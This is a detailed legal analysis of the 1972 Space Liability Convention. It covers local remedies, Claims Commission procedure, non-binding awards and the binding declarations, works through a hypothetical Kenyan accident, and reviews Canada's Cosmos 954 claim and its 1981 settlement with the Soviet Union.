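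The last reason is the treaty's timetable. The Convention's preamble recognises the need for "prompt payment" to victims, and Kerrest thinks a court case cannot be finished within the year that Article X allows to present a claim. If victims had to exhaust local remedies first, nearly every government would miss that deadline.

Under Article XI(1), the launching State loses the opportunity to provide redress through its own legal system first, which the judges in *Interhandel* wanted to protect. The loss is modest because the United States, for example, could still use the year of negotiation to check the medical records and repair bills, and to pay. The customary rule also exists to let a state correct its own wrong, but a claim for damage on the ground does not allege a wrong.

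### A state's own losses

Even without the Convention, Kenya would not have to exhaust local remedies over its damaged road. A state injured directly, rather than through one of its nationals, has what the International Law Commission calls "a distinct reason of its own" for bringing a claim.

One accident often injures both a State and its nationals, and under customary law someone must then decide whether the claim is direct or indirect. Under Article 14(3) of the Commission's draft, this depends on which injury predominates, so a tribunal looks at the subject of the dispute, the nature of the claim and the remedy requested. Damage to state property usually points to a direct claim, and a request for money on behalf of a national points to an indirect one. Some lawyers instead ask whether the government would have brought the claim if its national had not been injured. The Commission saw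 little difference between the two tests and kept only the first.

If the tank destroys a government bridge and slightly injures one person, Kenya's claim is mainly direct. If it destroys two hundred houses and a road sign, the claim is mainly indirect, and the United States could object that the homeowners should have sued first. Most cases are less obvious:

- When Iranian militants held American diplomats hostage in Tehran, the United States and the individual diplomats both suffered an injury. The International Court of Justice treated the claim as direct, because Iran had violated a duty to protect diplomats that it owed to the United States.
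- Switzerland tried to present *Interhandel* as a direct claim by arguing that the United States had ignored an international decision in the company's favour. The judges still saw a government pursuing its national's property.
- In *ELSI* the Americans argued that a breach of the treaty injured the United States itself. The chamber found that the alleged damage to the two companies "colours and pervades" the whole claim.
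- *Certain Iranian Assets* included claims by Iran in its own right and on behalf of its companies. The judges did not decide which were preponderant, because the companies had no effective remedy to exhaust.

Governments that use the Liability Convention can skip this sorting. Kerrest notes that the treaty does not distinguish between a state's direct claim and a claim for damage to a national, and Article XI(1) covers remedies available to either the state or the national. Kenya can include the road, the teacher and the cost of removing the fuel in one claim without weakening any part of it.

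The waiver in Article XI(1) has never affected a claim. As Pedrazzi recounts, Canada claimed its own search and clean-up costs over Cosmos 954, so customary law would not have required anyone to go to the Soviet courts first either. No government has yet used the waiver to claim for a private victim.

### When a lawsuit blocks the claim

Article XI(2) preserves the right of victims and states to sue in a launching State's courts. However, a state may not present a claim under the Convention for "the same damage for which a claim is being pursued" there or under another international agreement that binds the two states. Kerrest knew of no such agreement in 2001.

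A private victim who sues first can therefore prevent a government from using the treaty. Suppose that Kenya's deadline is again 10 March 2028 and the teacher sues the rocket company in Florida in June 2027.

If the teacher loses, nobody is pursuing a claim in the courts any longer, and Kenya may present one for the teacher's injuries. Kerrest finds this arrangement sensible in principle, because the treaty would serve as a safety net for victims whom the ordinary courts had failed. In practice, the deadline in Article X takes that protection away. Kenya would have a few weeks to act if the court dismissed the case in February 2028, and would be two years too late if the case ended in 2030.

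Kerrest looked for a way around the deadline and found two arguments. Under Article XI(1), a claim does not "require" prior exhaustion, which suggests that a victim may at least try the courts first, and that permission is of little use if the deadline passes in the meantime. The second argument is that Article XI(2), which begins "Nothing in this Convention shall prevent" a victim from suing, might override the deadline too. Kerrest doubted that either would succeed. The second is particularly weak because Article X leaves the teacher free to sue in Florida and only prevents Kenya from claiming afterwards.

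If the teacher drops the lawsuit in January 2028, Kenya can present its claim in February under the English text, since nobody is pursuing a lawsuit any longer. If the Kenyan embassy had already delivered a claim for the teacher's injuries while the lawsuit was running, it should deliver the claim again, because Kenya was not entitled to present it then and the United States could argue that it never counted.

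The French text of the *Convention on the international liability for damage caused by space objects* (1972), which is as authentic as the English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese texts, leaves more room for argument. It applies the restriction where a claim "est déjà introduite", or has already been lodged. Read literally, this could cover a lawsuit that the teacher lodged and then withdrew or lost. Kerrest noticed the difference but thought that both versions lead to the same conclusion. That is probably right, because the French words can also describe a lawsuit that is still before the court, and this reading fits both languages. It also fits the parties' stated aim of full compensation, which a permanent bar on anyone who had once sued would frustrate.

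**Only the teacher sues.** Article XI(2) bars a claim only for the same damage, so the teacher's lawsuit does not block a claim for the shopkeeper's separate injury or for Kenya's road, even though they arose from the same accident. If the teacher sued only for medical bills, a separate claim for the teacher's lost wages would be riskier. Article I defines damage to include "personal injury", and the United States could reply that the wages and the bills both result from one injury.

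Where the teacher sues also matters. The restriction covers only the courts and agencies of launching States, so a lawsuit in Nairobi would leave Kenya's claim intact. But a lawsuit in any launching State counts, even if Kenya claims against a different one. If a Turkish satellite launched from Florida falls on a Kenyan house and the owner sues in Ankara, then on the plain wording Kenya could not present a claim for the house to the United States.

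It can also help the teacher if Kenya presents its claim first. According to Pedrazzi's *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, the victim can still sue afterward unless the launching State's own law prevents it. The French text supports this reading, because "déjà" ("already") points to lawsuits that came before the claim. Kenya could therefore present its claim in May 2027 and the teacher could sue in June. If the lawsuit failed in 2030, Kenya would already have met the deadline.

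A legal adviser would do well to present the treaty claim before any victim sues, because the United States would probably refuse to negotiate over an injury that its courts were examining. No Claims Commission has ruled on this point.

### The courts' advantage

The launching State's courts can order payment and enforce the order, whereas a Claims Commission may only be able to recommend payment. A critic could therefore say that Article XI steers victims away from the only forum that can guarantee them payment.

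This criticism is unfair, because the first paragraph removes the obligation to go to court first but leaves the courts open. Gubrynowicz emphasises that the injured person chooses between the courts and the diplomatic route. Some victims will have good reason to sue. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* polluted the coast of Brittany, lawyers for the coastal towns went to a court in Chicago, even though an international convention already offered compensation for oil spills without proof of fault. Kerrest recalls this case and expects that victims of space accidents would often receive more from a judge than from a Commission.

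The table follows Kerrest's comparison of the two routes, for damage on the ground.

| | Launching State's courts | Claim under the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start | The victim | A government |
| What the claimant must prove | Depends on national law, and may include fault | That the space object caused the damage |
| Who pays | Often a private company, which may be insolvent | The launching State |
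| Upper limit | Possible | None |
| Who receives the money | The victim | The claimant State |
| Whether the decision binds | Yes | Only if both governments have agreed |

The United States came close to combining the advantages of both. Under its commercial space launch law, as Kerrest described it in 2001, the launch company's insurance pays for damage up to a set amount. The government covers successful claims above that amount, up to $1.5 billion, if Congress approves the money. Kerrest was certain that a victim of an American private launch would prefer this system to the treaty.

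After a very large accident, suing in the launching State's courts could be a bad choice. Kerrest once assumed that the Convention would require the United States to pay any damage above the ceiling, but came to think this was wrong, because a victim who sues gives up the treaty claim in practice. The teacher would lose nothing by this, since damages for a broken leg would not reach $1.5 billion, but the owners of a destroyed refinery might lose a great deal.

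The criticism is fairer when directed at Articles X and XI(2) together, because they make victims choose between a lawsuit and a treaty claim within months, before they know how a judge will treat their evidence or how hard their government will negotiate. The drafters could have avoided this by pausing the one-year deadline during a lawsuit, so that victims could try for a binding judgment first and still use the treaty if that failed.

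A government can also protect its people from a bad choice by paying them itself. Italy did this in a 1983 law, which Pedrazzi describes. Italians harmed by a foreign space object could receive compensation from the Italian state even if it had claimed and received nothing, or if it had presented no claim and no other government had obtained compensation for them. Italy therefore took on the risk that a launching State would refuse to pay. It did not take on that risk for foreigners injured in Italy, whom it would pay only after recovering money from the launching State.

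## Convening a Claims Commission, and what its award is worth

Suppose Kenya has presented a claim for its road and for the people hurt in the town, and the United States has offered a tenth of the sum. Under the Liability Convention, Kenya can take the dispute to a Claims Commission even if the United States objects. But the Commission can only recommend a payment unless both governments have agreed to be bound by its decision.

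### The year of negotiation

Under Article XIV, the year of negotiation that must come before a Commission starts when Kenya gives notice that it has submitted its documentation, not when its embassy delivers the claim. The documentation would include medical records, repair bills and the evidence that the tank came from an American rocket. If a government presents a claim without documentation to meet the Article X deadline, and then spends eight months collecting the documents, it must wait eight months longer before it can request a Commission.

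The claimant controls this date, because the year runs from its own notice, whether or not the launching State accepts that the file is complete. American officials could still keep asking for records and argue that the year had not begun, since no article defines "documentation". Kenya can protect itself by sending the notice on the same day as the claim, with a list of everything enclosed.

The procedure is harder to apply to damage that keeps growing. If, three years after the accident, Kenya adds the cost of cleaning the groundwater to its claim, Article XIV leaves open whether the two governments must negotiate for another year over the extra sum. Kenya might have to choose between requesting a Commission straight away for the injuries and the road, and waiting until it could claim for the whole loss.

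The Convention sets no deadline for requesting a Commission, so Kenya does not lose that right if it keeps negotiating after the year ends. The launching State may also request one, and might want to if a claimant were demanding an absurd sum in the press, because the Commission could publish a lower figure.

### Appointing the members

Each government appoints one member, and the two governments jointly choose the Chairman. If they cannot agree, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to choose one within two months. The Convention does not require members to have legal training or bar a government from appointing one of its own officials. The Commission decides where it sits and sets its own procedure.

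A three-member Commission decides by majority, so the Chairman cannot impose a figure alone. Suppose Kenya's appointee values the damage at $10 million, the American appointee at $1 million and the Chairman at $4 million. None of these sums has a majority, so the Chairman has to persuade one of the other members or move towards that member's figure.

Countries on the same side of a proceeding share a single appointee under Article XVII. If Kenya and India brought their claims together, they would have two months to agree on one. If they failed, the Chairman would sit alone, and the United States would lose its appointee too.

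### How long the launching State can hold out

If a launching State tries to block a Commission by refusing to appoint a member, Article XVI lets the other side ask for the Chairman to sit alone. Kenya would first need a Chairman. If the United States would not discuss one, Kenya would have to wait four months and then ask the Secretary-General to appoint one, which could take up to two more months. A good-faith disagreement over the Chairman could take just as long. By refusing to take part, the United States would give up its say in who decides the case, although Kenya would also lose its own appointee.

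The American member could also resign halfway through. The governments would then repeat the original appointment procedure, which could add another two months.

The United States could not stop the case by staying away from the hearings, because the Commission determines its own procedure and could hear Kenya alone. But the Convention gives the Commission no power to make a government or company hand over evidence. If the only proof of where the tank came from is in the launch company's flight records, Kenya might be unable to prove its case without American help.

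The launching State would have a better chance of blocking a Commission altogether if it denied that the Convention applies, for example by arguing that the tank was not American or that Kenya had missed the deadline. No article expressly empowers the Commission to rule on its own jurisdiction, but international tribunals usually do so anyway. The Secretary-General could therefore appoint a Chairman and let the Commission decide the objection.

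A Secretary-General who hesitated would be a more serious problem, because the Convention names no one else to act. The United States, Russia and China can each veto a Secretary-General's appointment in the Security Council, so a Secretary-General hoping for a second term might be slow to help a small country pursue a claim against one of them.

### From the accident to the award

The table uses the accident of 10 March 2027 and assumes both governments take all the time allowed for appointments. In the middle column, Kenya files its claim with all its documents on the day of the accident. In the right-hand column, it does so on the last permitted day.

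| Step | Claim at once | Claim on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya presents and documents the claim | 10 March 2027 | 10 March 2028 |
| The year of negotiation ends and Kenya requests a Commission | 10 March 2028 | 10 March 2029 |
| Time runs out for each side to appoint a member | 10 May 2028 | 10 May 2029 |
| Either side may turn to the Secretary-General | 10 July 2028 | 10 July 2029 |
| The Secretary-General appoints a Chairman by | 10 September 2028 | 10 September 2029 |
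| The Commission gives its award by | 10 September 2029 | 10 September 2030 |
| Time since the accident | 30 months | 42 months |

If the launching State uses all the time it is allowed, 30 months is a theoretical minimum, because no government could document a claim on the day of an accident. If the two governments agree on a Chairman within two months of the request, they save four months in either column.

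The wait can also be longer because Article XIX sets no limit on how far the Commission may extend its one-year deadline. The year begins on the day the Commission is established, but the Convention does not define that day. The table assumes it is the day the Chairman takes office, though a Chairman might argue for a later date, such as that of the first meeting.

Oddly, the Convention sets no deadline for a launching State to pay an award, although it gives an intergovernmental organisation six months to pay compensation it owes before the claimant can turn to the organisation's members.

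Thirty months is a long time for a teacher who cannot work, but it is quick for international litigation. The lawsuit in *Interhandel* was still unfinished after more than ten years.

### Costs, and help before the award

The two governments normally split the Commission's expenses equally, so Kenya could have to pay half even if it won. For a single broken leg, that half might exceed the compensation, which gives a government another reason to combine small injuries in one claim. Article XX does not make clear whether the Commission could also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

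The Convention does not provide for interim payments. No Commission exists to order one for at least the first year, and once it does, its task under Article XVIII is to decide whether the claim is valid and how much the launching State owes. The Chairman might use the Commission's control over procedure to suggest that the United States pay undisputed hospital bills early, but the United States could decline.

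Article XXI covers emergencies in which the damage presents "a large-scale danger to human life" or seriously interferes with a population's living conditions or the functioning of vital centres. If the injured country asks for help, the parties to the Convention, and the launching State in particular, must "examine the possibility" of providing appropriate and rapid assistance, but they do not have to provide it.

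Three injuries and a damaged road would not meet this test, but a satellite that scattered radioactive fuel over a city probably would. If states wrote the same test into a treaty on AI disasters, the failure of hospitals and a power grid would probably meet it too.

Asking for help does not reduce Kenya's claim, because Article XXI leaves the parties' other rights and obligations unchanged. But refusing to help could cost the launching State money. *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1973), an article in the *Canadian Yearbook of International Law*, observes that such a State may have missed an opportunity to lessen the damage. If the United States did not send specialists who could have contained a fuel leak in a week, it would face a larger bill for the clean-up.

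### Why the award is only a recommendation

The negotiators spent most of the 1960s on the treaty. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs lists an American proposal from 1962, a Belgian one from 1963 and a Hungarian one from 1964, followed by drafts from India, Italy and others. In December 1969 the General Assembly expressed its "deepest dissatisfaction" that the work was still unfinished.

One obstacle was deciding which country's law to use for calculating compensation. Canada wanted the claimant's law. France and several other countries preferred the law of the place where the damage happened, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary favoured the launching State's law. Critics of Canada's proposal pointed out that a claimant could increase the compensation owed by passing a special statute after an accident. Under the Soviet proposal, a launching State could reduce it in the same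 way.

The delegates settled on the formula in Article XII, which requires the Commission to apply international law and "the principles of justice and equity" to restore the victim to the position before the damage. The formula includes no scale of payments, so two Commissions could value the same broken leg very differently, depending on whether they looked at wages and medical costs in Kenya or in the United States.

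The other obstacle was disagreement over whether a tribunal could bind the launching State. The Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania refused to accept compulsory adjudication with a binding decision. According to *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, there would probably have been no treaty without a compromise on this point.

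France had argued for compulsory arbitration but gave way in stages. In a December 1970 debate, its delegate, Deleau, said France would now accept arbitration that depended on both sides agreeing to it, and an approach to compensation that relied partly on what he called "very vague principles of justice and equity" (UN General Assembly, *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space*, 1970).

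In return, France insisted that the treaty, at a minimum, promise full reparation and provide an impartial committee of three, with the Secretary-General naming the third member if the parties could not agree. The committee's conclusions could be non-binding, but they had to be public and end the procedure. Articles XII, XV and XIX now contain nearly all of these terms.

Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden reserved their positions when the UN's outer space committee adopted the draft in 1971, mainly because they doubted the articles on compensation and on settling disputes. The UN General Assembly's *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1971) reproduces the extra paragraph that Canada proposed for Article XIX on 8 November. Under it, any party could declare "at any time" that it would recognise Commission decisions as binding in relation to other States that had accepted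 the same obligation.

Three days later Belgium, speaking for the draft's sponsors, offered a weaker version that left Article XIX unchanged and put a similar sentence in the Assembly's resolution commending the treaty. That sentence became paragraph 3 of Resolution 2777, which "notes" that a State may make such a declaration "on becoming a Party to the Convention". Canada accepted this and did not press its amendment to a vote, but still abstained on the draft, along with Iran, Japan and Sweden.

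On 29 November 1971 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 93 votes to none, with the same four abstaining, according to the UN General Assembly's *1998th Plenary Meeting* (1971). The American delegate, astronaut Alan Shepard, said the treaty should let victims reasonably expect prompt and fair compensation.

Canada lost less than it seems, because paragraph 3 gives States no new power. Article XIX(2) already makes a decision binding "if the parties have so agreed" and does not fix a time or form for the agreement, so a State that joined without a declaration can still make one. Canada's version would have made the option more visible to governments deciding whether to join, because it would have put the option in the treaty itself and required the depositary governments to circulate each declaration.

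### What "final and recommendatory" requires

Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Commission gives "a final and recommendatory award". The award is final because the Convention provides no appeal and no second Commission, and recommendatory because neither side has to carry it out. Kenya could reject an award of $1 million, and the United States could refuse to pay one of $10 million.

Both governments must "consider in good faith" what the Commission recommends. The Convention does not define this duty, but a government would clearly break it by announcing in advance that it would ignore any award. Refusing to pay part of an award would clearly be allowed if the government's officials had studied the reasons, found that the Commission had counted a hospital bill twice, and paid everything except the duplicate charge.

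The difficult case is a government that finds nothing wrong with the award but refuses to pay because it would rather keep the money. Its refusal has nothing to do with the award's merits, so it is hard to say that it considered the award in good faith. But Kenya would have trouble proving that motive, because the Commission must give reasons for its award while the launching State does not have to explain why it disagrees. British officials easily met a similar duty in *Abbasi*, where a court could at least check whether they had considered the request, whereas Article XIX assigns no one to check.

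Only the Commission's award is "recommendatory." The launching State's duty to pay compensation comes from Article II and binds it whether or not a Commission ever sits. The United States may disagree with the Commission about whether it owes money and how much, but if the Commission is right, the United States still owes the money and breaks the treaty by withholding it. Kenya could keep making that argument after the award, with a neutral body's published reasons to support it.

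A binding decision would settle the amount owed, but the Convention has no mechanism for enforcing it. To collect, Kenya would still depend on diplomatic pressure or on countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owed to the other State.

During the treaty talks of the 1960s, Australia, France and Japan suggested a stronger remedy, which would let a country keep a fallen space object until the launching State had paid for the damage. The Soviet delegate wanted a rule that compensation claims would not justify seizing a spacecraft. The Liability Convention contains neither rule.

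### The ten binding declarations

As of July 2025, Verdragenbank listed ten States that had declared they would treat Commission decisions as binding.

| State | Date | Towards whom |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 12 April 1972 | States that reciprocate |
| Ireland | 29 June 1972 | States that accept the same obligation |
| New Zealand | 30 October 1974 | No condition |
| Canada | 20 February 1975 | States that accept the same obligation |
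| Sweden | 15 June 1976 | States that accept the same obligation |
| Denmark | 1 April 1977 | States that accept the same obligation |
| Austria | 10 January 1980 | States that accept the same obligation |
| Netherlands | 17 February 1981 | States that accept the same obligation |
| Norway | 4 May 1995 | States that accept the same obligation |
| Finland | 5 October 2001 | States that accept the same obligation |

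Eight of the ten declarations accepting a Commission's award as binding came within a decade of the treaty's opening for signature, and none came after 2001. The United States, Russia and China have not made one, and neither have some of the countries that argued for binding decisions. Canada, Sweden, Iran and Japan abstained in 1971, but only Canada and Sweden later made declarations. France has not made one either.

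Ten States form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), out of 4,950 among the Convention's 100 parties. So a binding decision is available in advance for about 0.9% of the pairs that could have a dispute.

Even this figure is too generous, because accidents are not spread evenly among pairs of countries. A large piece of debris is much more likely to come from an American, Russian or Chinese rocket than from an Austrian one, and no country can count on a binding decision against any of those three.

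The rules on joint launches can partly get around this. Suppose a Canadian government satellite launches from Florida and later falls on a Swedish farm. Canada and the United States are both launching States, and Sweden may claim the full sum from either. It should choose Canada, because Sweden and Canada have both made the declaration and the Commission's decision would bind them. Canada could then seek a contribution from the United States.

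New Zealand promised to accept as binding the decisions of "any Claims Commission established in accordance with Article XIV". Unlike the standard formula, its promise does not require the other country to have made the same one. It also does not mention Resolution 2777, which would have introduced the idea of reciprocity.

This matters because Rocket Lab, an American company, launches satellites from New Zealand. If one of its rockets damaged a house in Kenya, New Zealand would be a launching State, and Kenya could declare in writing that it also accepted the Commission's decision as binding. The parties would then "have so agreed", as Article XIX(2) requires. The text of New Zealand's declaration does not support limiting it to States with declarations of their own, though New Zealand might argue that this was all it meant.

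The wording is less attractive when New Zealand is the claimant. If an American rocket damaged a New Zealand farm, the award would be only a recommendation under the Convention, because the United States would not have agreed to be bound. But the United States could argue that New Zealand had still promised to accept the award. New Zealand might then have to accept a disappointing sum, even though the United States could legally refuse to pay it.

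If New Zealand's promise applies to all 99 other parties, it adds 90 pairs to the 45, for a total of 135, or 2.7% of all pairs. In those 90 pairs, only New Zealand has committed itself in advance.

A country that declares on the standard terms that it will treat the Commission's awards as binding takes on no obligation until another country does the same, which limits its risk. The risk is greater for a country that launches many rockets, because it can expect to be the one paying. Such a country can also be a victim. The UN's records include two letters from September 1970 in which the United States reported recovering four objects from space on its territory. But the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Convention without a declaration, and neither the United States nor Russia has added one since.

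### Other ways to a binding decision

Article XIX(2) lets two governments agree after an accident, at any point before the award, that the Commission's decision will bind them. They can shape the agreement to suit the case. The United States, for example, might admit that the tank was American and agree to a binding decision on the amount alone, perhaps with an upper limit. This would suit a launching State that wants to close the matter and needs a neutral figure to put before its legislature, but one that expects to lose a large sum has little reason to sign.

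The governments could also choose arbitration instead of a Commission. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague that administers arbitrations, adopted optional rules for space disputes in 2011. Awards under these rules are final and binding. Companies and private individuals can use the rules as well as States, so the injured teacher could in principle arbitrate directly against the rocket company.

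However, the rules apply only if both sides agree to use them. A satellite operator and a launch company can agree to them in a contract before anything goes wrong. The teacher has no such contract, so the company would have to consent after its tank had broken the teacher's leg. Routte (2024), in *Is Space Arbitration the Next Frontier?*, finds that these rules, and an earlier draft convention by the International Law Association, have gained little or no traction in the space industry.

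Arbitration also carries a risk under Article XI(2), which bars a claim under the Convention while a claim for the same damage is proceeding under another agreement between the two States. If Kenya signed an arbitration agreement first and the arbitration failed after Article X's deadline had passed, Kenya could lose both ways of claiming. It should present its claim under the Convention before it signs, and have the United States confirm in the agreement that the claim remains open.

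Some writers want binding arbitration for everyone. Uluç (2023), in *Binding Arbitration of Disputes Arising from Space Accidents*, points out that only one of the five UN space treaties has any mechanism for resolving disputes. He calls this gap a "legal black hole" and looks to arbitration as a remedy.

Routte would amend the Liability Convention to give companies as well as States access to binding arbitration. Isnardi (2020), in *Problems with Enforcing International Space Law on Private Actors*, goes further and supports creating a new international organisation, or strengthening the UN outer space committee, to both regulate private space activity and decide the disputes.

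An amendment would face the same resistance that produced the 1971 compromise. Under Article XXV, it takes effect only once a majority of the parties, currently 51 States, have accepted it, and it binds only the States that accept it. The United States, Russia and China could decline to accept it, just as they have not made declarations. Two States that want binding decisions between themselves can get them much sooner if each makes a declaration.

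### Whether a public award would be paid

A launching State might pay an award that it is free to ignore, because it cannot keep the award secret. The Commission publishes the award and sends a certified copy to the Secretary-General. Kenya can then cite a neutral body's figure for what it is owed, rather than only its own, and newspapers, legislators and other governments can use that figure to press the United States to pay.

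The award may also make payment easier to justify at home. A foreign ministry that agrees to pay $4 million in private talks has to defend the sum to its finance ministry as a bargain it struck, but it can present a Commission's award of the same sum as the result of a fair procedure. A government that expects to bring its own claims someday also has an interest in other countries taking such awards seriously.

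The prospect of an award can affect negotiations even if the Commission never sits. The first award would be the only decision on how to calculate compensation under Article XII, and later claimants would cite it. A country that launches rockets every week might pay a little more to settle a claim and avoid setting that precedent.

No Claims Commission has ever sat, and Canada settled without requesting one, so nobody knows whether a government would pay an award. The four countries that abstained in 1971 knew that awards would be published with reasons, and still thought the arrangement inadequate.

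Publicity can hurt the claimant too. If the Commission found that the evidence did not connect the tank to an American rocket, the United States could quote that public finding in reply to every later request, and Kenya would have paid half the Commission's costs. A government with weak evidence may do better to accept a modest offer during the year of negotiation.

The pressure also varies between governments. One that values its relations with the claimant and faces a critical press at home has reasons to pay a few million dollars to settle the matter. But such a government would probably have made a reasonable offer in the negotiations anyway, unless the two sides disagreed in good faith about what caused the damage or what it cost. A Commission could help a great deal with that kind of disagreement, but could do much less about a government that accepts the facts and has decided not to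 pay.

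## The Cosmos 954 claim, and why no Commission has been convened

Canada abstained on the Liability Convention, partly because Claims Commission awards would not be binding, but had to rely on it six years later. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada. The Canadian government spent nearly C$14 million finding and removing the radioactive debris, claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union, and accepted C$3 million in April 1981. Neither government requested a Claims Commission.

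### The crash and the search

Cosmos 954 used radar to follow warships. Pietkiewicz (2023), in *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice*, explains that the radar needed a lot of energy and a low orbit, where drag on large solar panels would have brought the satellite down too early. Its designers therefore gave it a uranium reactor. At the end of the satellite's life, a rocket motor was meant to lift the reactor into an orbit where it would stay for at least 250 years. If that failed, the reactor was meant to burn up in the atmosphere. Ground operators lost control of the satellite on 28 October 1977, about six weeks after launch, and it never received their command to lift the reactor.

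The United States warned Canada on 19 January 1978 that Cosmos 954 might fall on Canadian territory, according to *L'apport du Canada en matière de responsabilité internationale* (1980) by Farand, then a lawyer in Canada's foreign ministry. The Soviet Union gave Canada no warning because it expected any debris to land near the Aleutian Islands.

According to Canada's statement of claim, reproduced on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the United States offered help within minutes of the re-entry, and Canada accepted. Later that day the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials to expect at most insignificant local pollution, and offered to send specialists. The officials replied that they urgently needed answers to their questions about the reactor. They asked again several times, and received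 the most useful answers only on 31 May, four months after the crash.

Meanwhile, aircraft with radiation detectors searched about 124,000 square kilometres. All but two of the fragments found this way were radioactive, some of them enough to kill. The searchers recovered only about 0.1% of the satellite's power source, according to the Canadian government page *COSMOS 954*. Farand knew of no harm to anyone's health.

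### What Canada claimed, and for whom

Canada told the Soviet embassy in February 1978 that it intended to make a claim, but did not present it until 23 January 1979. Farand explains that Canada waited because it wanted to calculate its costs as precisely as possible, and the search had ended only in October 1978. The statement of claim divides the costs between two periods.

| Period in 1978 | Spent (C$) | Claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
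|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

Canada asked for less than half of what it had spent because it left out everything it would have paid for even if the satellite had stayed in orbit, such as the ordinary wages of government staff. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in the *Canadian Yearbook of International Law*, attributes this choice to a strict reading of Article XII, the article on compensation.

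The claim also left out the cost of American help. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) puts that cost at about $3 million, of which $2 million was extra spending caused by the search. The United States had not made repayment a condition of helping.

Canada claimed directly, and only for its government's own costs, without espousing a claim for any individual. Its statement of claim refers to the danger to people and property but names no injured person. Canada could have tried to espouse a claim for people at Baker Lake, near the eastern end of the debris field, who had asked a visiting officer what the radiation would do to the caribou, the fish and themselves. Schwartz and Berlin think such anxiety could plausibly count as an "impairment of health" under the Convention. They admit that its extent would have been hard to estimate, and the government's expenses were much easier to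 prove.

The statement of claim also prepared for the talks to fail. Canada reserved three rights:

- to claim for damage that it had not yet identified or that might occur later;
- to recover all its costs if the case went to a Claims Commission, although the Convention's default is an equal split of the Commission's expenses;
- to receive interest on whatever sum a Commission declared payable, starting from the date of the award.

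### The dates

Canada met the one-year limit for presenting a claim with a day to spare. Schwartz and Berlin date the re-entry to 23 January 1978 and the formal claim to 23 March 1979, which would incorrectly make the claim two months late.

The documents show otherwise. The statement of claim puts the re-entry at 11:53 Greenwich Mean Time on 24 January 1978. *Canada* (1979) reprints the diplomatic correspondence in *International Legal Materials*, and the editors' headnote dates Canada's first note 23 January 1979 and its second 15 March. Farand gives the same two dates, and a footnote in Schwartz and Berlin's own article dates the statement of claim 23 January.

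The note of 15 March gave the costs of the second period and a list of the recovered debris. It also lowered the claim. Farand gives the final figure as C$6,026,083.56, which is C$15,091.14 less than the sum in the statement of claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January 1978 | Cosmos 954 breaks up over Canada |
| 23 January 1979 | Canada presents its claim |
| 15 March 1979 | Canada delivers the last of its documents |
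| 2 May 1979 | The Soviet Union sends a first reply |
| February 1980 | First negotiating session |
| 15 March 1980 | A year has passed since Canada completed its documents |
| June and November 1980 | Second and third negotiating sessions |
| 2 April 1981 | The two governments sign the settlement |

Farand dates the start of the one-year negotiation period to 15 March 1979, when Canada completed its documentation. On that reading, Canada could first have requested a Commission in mid-March 1980, 51 days later than if it had sent all the documents in the first batch.

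### Two years of talks

In its reply of 2 May 1979, the Soviet Union pointed out that the space treaties require states to return astronauts and, on request, space objects that land on their territory. It also called the crash an "unintentional emergency landing". Schwartz and Berlin suspect that Soviet lawyers had in mind the old rule that a ship in distress may enter a foreign port. They doubt the rule would have helped, because a ship that enters a port under it must still pay for the damage it does there. Also, no one was trying to save Cosmos 954, which the Soviet Union had hoped would burn up.

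Canadian officials do not seem to have counted this as an answer to their claim. The foreign ministry told Christol that it had received no substantial response by 31 October 1979 (*International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, 1980). At a meeting in New York that September, the Soviet representative had said only that Canada could expect a response.

Negotiations began in February 1980, about a month before Canada could first request a Commission. Canada did not request one when that date came, and the two sides met again in June and November.

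A Commission would probably not have been faster than negotiation. If Canada had requested one on 15 March 1980 and the Soviet Union had used all the time the Convention allows, the award would have been due on 15 September 1981. If they had agreed on a Chairman within two months, it would have been due in mid-May 1981. The two governments settled before either date, just over 38 months after the crash.

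An award also would not have bound the Soviet Union, which had made no declaration like Canada's of 1975. Even if a Commission had recommended that it pay the full C$6 million, the Soviet Union could have refused to pay anything.

Canada had three main concerns when states drafted the Convention, according to Beesley, Sproule and Collins (1988) in *L'apport du Canada au droit spatial et au contrôle des armements*. It opposed a ceiling on compensation and separate treatment for nuclear damage, and other delegations came to agree on both points. The agreement on nuclear damage mattered in 1978, because a treaty that excluded such damage would have been almost no use in the Cosmos 954 claim. Canada also wanted the Claims Commission's decisions to be binding, which Beesley and colleagues consider probably the most important of the three concerns, but it did not succeed.

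### What the Protocol closed

The settlement is a Protocol of three articles. In the first article of the official text published by the Government of Canada (1981), the Soviet Union agrees to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. In the second, Canada agrees to accept the money on the same terms. The third brings the Protocol into force on signature.

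The Protocol contains no admission of liability. It does not mention the Liability Convention, damage or compensation, and it describes the event as a disintegration, a neutral term. A later claimant cannot cite it as proof that the Soviet Union accepted clean-up costs as damage.

The words "all matters" also cover much more than the invoices. In 1979 Canada reserved the right to claim for damage that appeared later, but it gave up that right in 1981, when nearly all of the reactor's fuel was still unaccounted for. If a hunter had developed cancer ten years later and doctors had traced it to the satellite, Canada could no longer have claimed compensation from the Soviet Union. The hunter would have had no part in the negotiations, and the C$3 million included nothing for private victims because Canada had not claimed anything for them.

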